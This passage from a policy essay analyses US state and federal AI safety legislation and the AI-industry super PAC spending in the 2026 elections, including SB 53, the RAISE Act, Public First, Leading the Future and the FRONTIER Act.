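| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalties | A share of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 applies most of its duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Advocates lost nearly every provision that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, but they kept the requirement that companies tell the public and the state what they are doing. Anthropic, which already published a plan of the kind the bill requires, endorsed it.

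It is unclear whether SB 1047 was a mistake. It took a year of its supporters' time and gave the industry practice in fighting them. But Newsom set up the expert group because he had to say something after vetoing a bill with famous supporters, and SB 53 may have looked moderate only because people remembered SB 1047. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, but SB 53 does too, so that objection can't have been decisive. He seems to have minded the duties SB 1047 imposed more than its threshold for which models were covered. The two years are therefore better evidence that persistent professionals can get a disclosure law than that they can get anything stronger.

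### Other states

New York followed a similar course. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had studied computer science and worked at the software company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The agreed changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. But New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and added a new office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also took up the subject in SB 315.

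Utah's attempt failed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Four months later, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary can't show that the bill helped him, but writing it evidently didn't end his political career. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he told a panel in December he would reintroduce the bill.

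States can also weaken their own AI laws. Colorado passed a broad one in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker one based on giving people notice, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing. The same spring and summer, the White House asked Congress for a light national standard, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed to declare some state AI laws invalid. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main federal attempts to override state laws over the previous year was a statute. Much of what full-time advocates have achieved is preventing such a statute, which is easy to overlook because a defeated bill produces no visible change.

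### Why the Center for AI Policy closed its doors

Lobbyists in Washington achieved less. The Center for AI Policy published a model bill in 2024 that would have required a permit to build the most powerful systems, but Congress didn't take it up. Open Philanthropy decided by early 2025 not to fund the group, no other large donor did either, and the group ran out of money.

Green-Lowe, its director, concluded that the funders were biased towards people like themselves. He looked up the staff of five grantmakers that together supplied most of the field's money. He found one person with clear experience in political advocacy, five who might have had some, and ten with a little. He counted each of the five as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of five political experts, compared with 19 researchers.

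The funders have said little in public. Several corrected errors in a draft of Green-Lowe's criticism, but none gave an explanation that satisfied him. They consult people with political experience, but he thinks that many of these advisers are too junior and that funders are not obliged to listen to them. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, and another funder, Longview Philanthropy, advertised for one soon afterwards. One grantmaker told him that public complaints like his would make such people harder to recruit.

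Green-Lowe's count shows that the funders lacked political experience, but not that this explains their decision. He infers bias because he believes he has refuted every good reason for preferring research, and a funder might disagree. Someone with twenty years on Capitol Hill might also have turned down a group that asked for a permit requirement when few legislators had heard of the problem, for fear of making a more modest request harder to win later. But the funders could have settled much of this by publishing their reasons. The group's failure to get a federal law passed proves little either way, because nobody else had managed it. A funder could have learned more by checking how many legislators the group had persuaded to sponsor or amend a bill.

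### The elections of 2026

A year later, money was less scarce, and two networks of super PACs entered the congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, one from each party, and its backers include Anthropic.

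| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41 or 42 |
| Share who won | 59% | 85% or 88% |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, which got Public First's spending from the group itself. Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures. PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's candidate in one of them, Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith, lost. The other race could still raise Leading the Future's wins from 41 to 42.

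The two networks' spending adds up to at least $117 million, but a tracker run by the writer Molly White shows only $79 million from AI super PACs in House and Senate races. The networks' own totals probably include spending that the tracker leaves out, such as the over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

The most expensive fight came in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher campaigned on AI safety as well, so the safety side lost its champion but not necessarily a vote in Congress. Leicht adds that Lasher had been the presumptive nominee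 from the start. He might have won if neither network had spent anything, so the result doesn't show that Leading the Future's spending defeated Bores. Leading the Future could still claim that it had punished a legislator for regulating AI, which might deter others.

Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. After the race, many of OpenAI's employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he withdrew a further $25 million he had planned to give. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, announced in October that he wouldn't donate again.

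Public First's clearest successes were the wins of two candidates who had worked on state AI laws. Wiener won a House seat in California, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write the Colorado law that the state has since replaced, unseated a Republican in Colorado. The network had given $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It was less successful with Republicans. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win his primary, but he then lost to the Democrat in a district that the state had redrawn to favour Republicans.

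In the general election, the AI industry spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Published figures for the spending behind Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives the lowest, "over $2 million", which covers only American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm. The highest also includes Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. NDTV Profit and White both put the total at about $4.1 million, probably from filings made before the last purchases. Because super PACs report their spending in stages, $4.8 million is the best figure for the two committees together.

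### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but this doesn't show that Leading the Future spent its money better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. To use invented probabilities, suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning before it spent anything, and the other eight had an even chance. It could then expect 42 wins even if its money had no effect. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had an even chance, it could expect 8.5 wins. It won ten, but the probability of winning ten or more by chance would be about 31%. A fair comparison would use forecasts made before either network spent anything.

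*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) says that industry groups deliberately back near-certain winners to earn loyalty and improve their win rates. The side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. Those losing campaigns received $74.7 million, but more than $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money in one Senate race in Ohio, so the total is very weak evidence about AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that most of the two industries' combined money in competitive races backed losers.

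There was also a Democratic landslide. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, including one in Mississippi, which Trump had carried by nearly 23 points (The Korea Times, *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator*, 2026). Some won with little money. Lakesha Womack, a first-time candidate in rural North Carolina, had spent $55,000 by mid-October and ran no television advertisements. She beat a sitting congressman who had spent nearly $2 million, in a district that Trump had won by 14 points (The Connector, *The Democrats Who Weren’t Supposed to Win*). If a super PAC had bought $1 million of advertisements for Womack, it would now be taking credit for a victory that she won without its help.

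Anger about data centres makes the results even harder to interpret. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures against data centres, by Stan's count. This is a big change from the earlier polls in which hardly anyone named AI safety as a priority. But people are poor judges of what decided their vote, and the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, so voters worried about electricity bills would give the same answer as voters worried about extinction.

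Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania won after campaigning on such worries. Brad Carson, one of Public First's leaders, thinks Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you." Her defeat doesn't quite show that, because she might have lost by more if she had opposed data centres. Many candidates also win in a landslide regardless of what they say about AI.

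To find out what the money did, someone would have to compare the candidates a network backed with others from the same party who ran in districts with similar voting histories and were equally likely to win beforehand. Suppose that Democrats whom Public First backed improved on their party's 2024 result by ten points, and similar Democrats without its help improved by eight. The landslide would explain the eight points. The money might explain the other two, but so might the network's tendency to choose candidates who are already doing well. The best remedy would be for the network to list twenty equally promising candidates, back ten of them at random and follow all twenty. Donors would probably dislike this, but it would cost no more than choosing by instinct.

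In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising change hardly anyone's vote in an American general election. The effects were larger in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. The AI networks seem to have reached a similar view. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. If Public First changed any result, it was probably a primary, perhaps that of Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, where the group spent over $1.6 million and she won narrowly, according to NDTV Profit.

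Helping a candidate win a seat also doesn't guarantee their vote on a law. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Money may matter more by deterring legislators from proposing bills, but that effect is hard to measure because the bills would never be written. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that on AI, members of Congress will now fear voters more than the industry's money.

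### Whose politics is it?

Public First's funding raises a different doubt, because the network wants to regulate the systems that Anthropic builds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and Sledge reports that the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went towards elections. That condition has limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff, other donors can pay for advertisements instead.

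One way to judge whether Public First's work is safety advocacy or industry politics is to look at how much each law would hurt its donor, Anthropic. SB 53 burdens Anthropic very little, since the company already published a safety plan, and it may even help Anthropic if its rivals were less careful. A moratorium would take away most of Anthropic's business. As long as Public First supports only laws like SB 53, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it serves safety or Anthropic, because either aim would lead it to support them. A law that Anthropic opposed and independent safety researchers supported would be a much better test.

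The donors may be sincere. Financial interest alone doesn't explain why Anthropic asks for rules, since Leading the Future's donors also have large stakes in AI and want the opposite. But Public First's staff may find it as hard to criticise Anthropic as Ngo found it to criticise OpenAI. Public First is most reasonably described as doing safety advocacy within limits that one AI company can accept. We can therefore learn something from its results about the prospects for disclosure and audits, but almost nothing about those for a treaty.

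Other political spending doesn't have this problem but serves different aims. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that started in June and describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent over $1 million against each of two congressional candidates, a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana. Both lost. The group's founder attributed the results to a revolt against data centres and the technology industry, which is a much broader cause than preventing catastrophe.

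### Leicht's warning about new donors

Far more money may be coming. In *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers go public. Many of them care about safety and will want to spend on politics. He fears that all their money will pass through a few organisations committed to the same strategy.

His main evidence is the fate of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented that June. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened the government's testing centre. In return, the industry would have got a three-year ban on many state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports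 that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, went further and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements ignored what the draft would do for safety and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. One ended with a vigil for dead children. If his description is fair, this is an odd kind of softened message, because it avoids the subject of extinction but is far more alarming than a briefing about it. Leicht worries less about this draft, which he thought would fail anyway, than about the next politician who wants to try a compromise and has seen what happened to Trahan.

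Leicht also thinks that concentrated spending provokes opposition. When one recognisable network backs a candidate, its rival has a reason to attack that candidate and can do so for much less money, as in Bores's race. He reports that congressional leaders have been encouraging members to take no position on AI. He proposes many separate groups, some conservative, some friendly to technology and some in favour of a pause, so that opponents can't attack them as one faction.

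Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and some donors will find his advice self-serving, since commentators who disagree with the main groups would benefit from it. The advice also has a practical weakness, because a legislator who hears five safety groups ask for five different laws may conclude that the experts don't know what they want. Leicht replies that they don't know, and that agreeing too early on one law would be worse. He may be right about donors, who can afford to fund several approaches. But Congress will probably pass at most one major law on the subject, and the groups would eventually have to agree on it.

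### What Congress has done since

The compromise that safety groups refused has returned in a form they like better. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It goes well beyond SB 53 by requiring outside audits and incident reports and letting the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But it would also stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits or incidents.

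On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed to change this. Under her revision, state laws that protect people more than the federal law does would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

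Safety groups bet in June that waiting would bring better terms, and on paper it has. It is unclear how much they caused the improvement, since it came just after a landslide that they didn't cause. The better terms may also be harder to pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will have 56 senators, so they need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than the Democrats have. If the bill fails because it falls a few Republican votes short, June's compromise will look better than it did at the time.

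Much more demanding proposals have also reached Congress. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that William Lawrence, an incoming representative from Michigan, called for a pause during his campaign. Any member can introduce a bill, and these proposals have no obvious way past the Senate or the president. But a legislator can now support a ban on superintelligence and still win an election, at least in a year like 2026.

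In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to help write bills and to quickly work out what went wrong when an AI system fails. The members will need technical advice, some of it at short notice.

Congress moved faster on two other subjects. The Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for infrastructure, and the House was due to vote on it on 1 December, according to Neenan (2026), in *Democrats Likely to Push for Further Amendments to Permitting Bill*. Congress also came closer to restricting exports of AI chips. Legislators could act quickly because several bills on chip exports already existed, and leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill.
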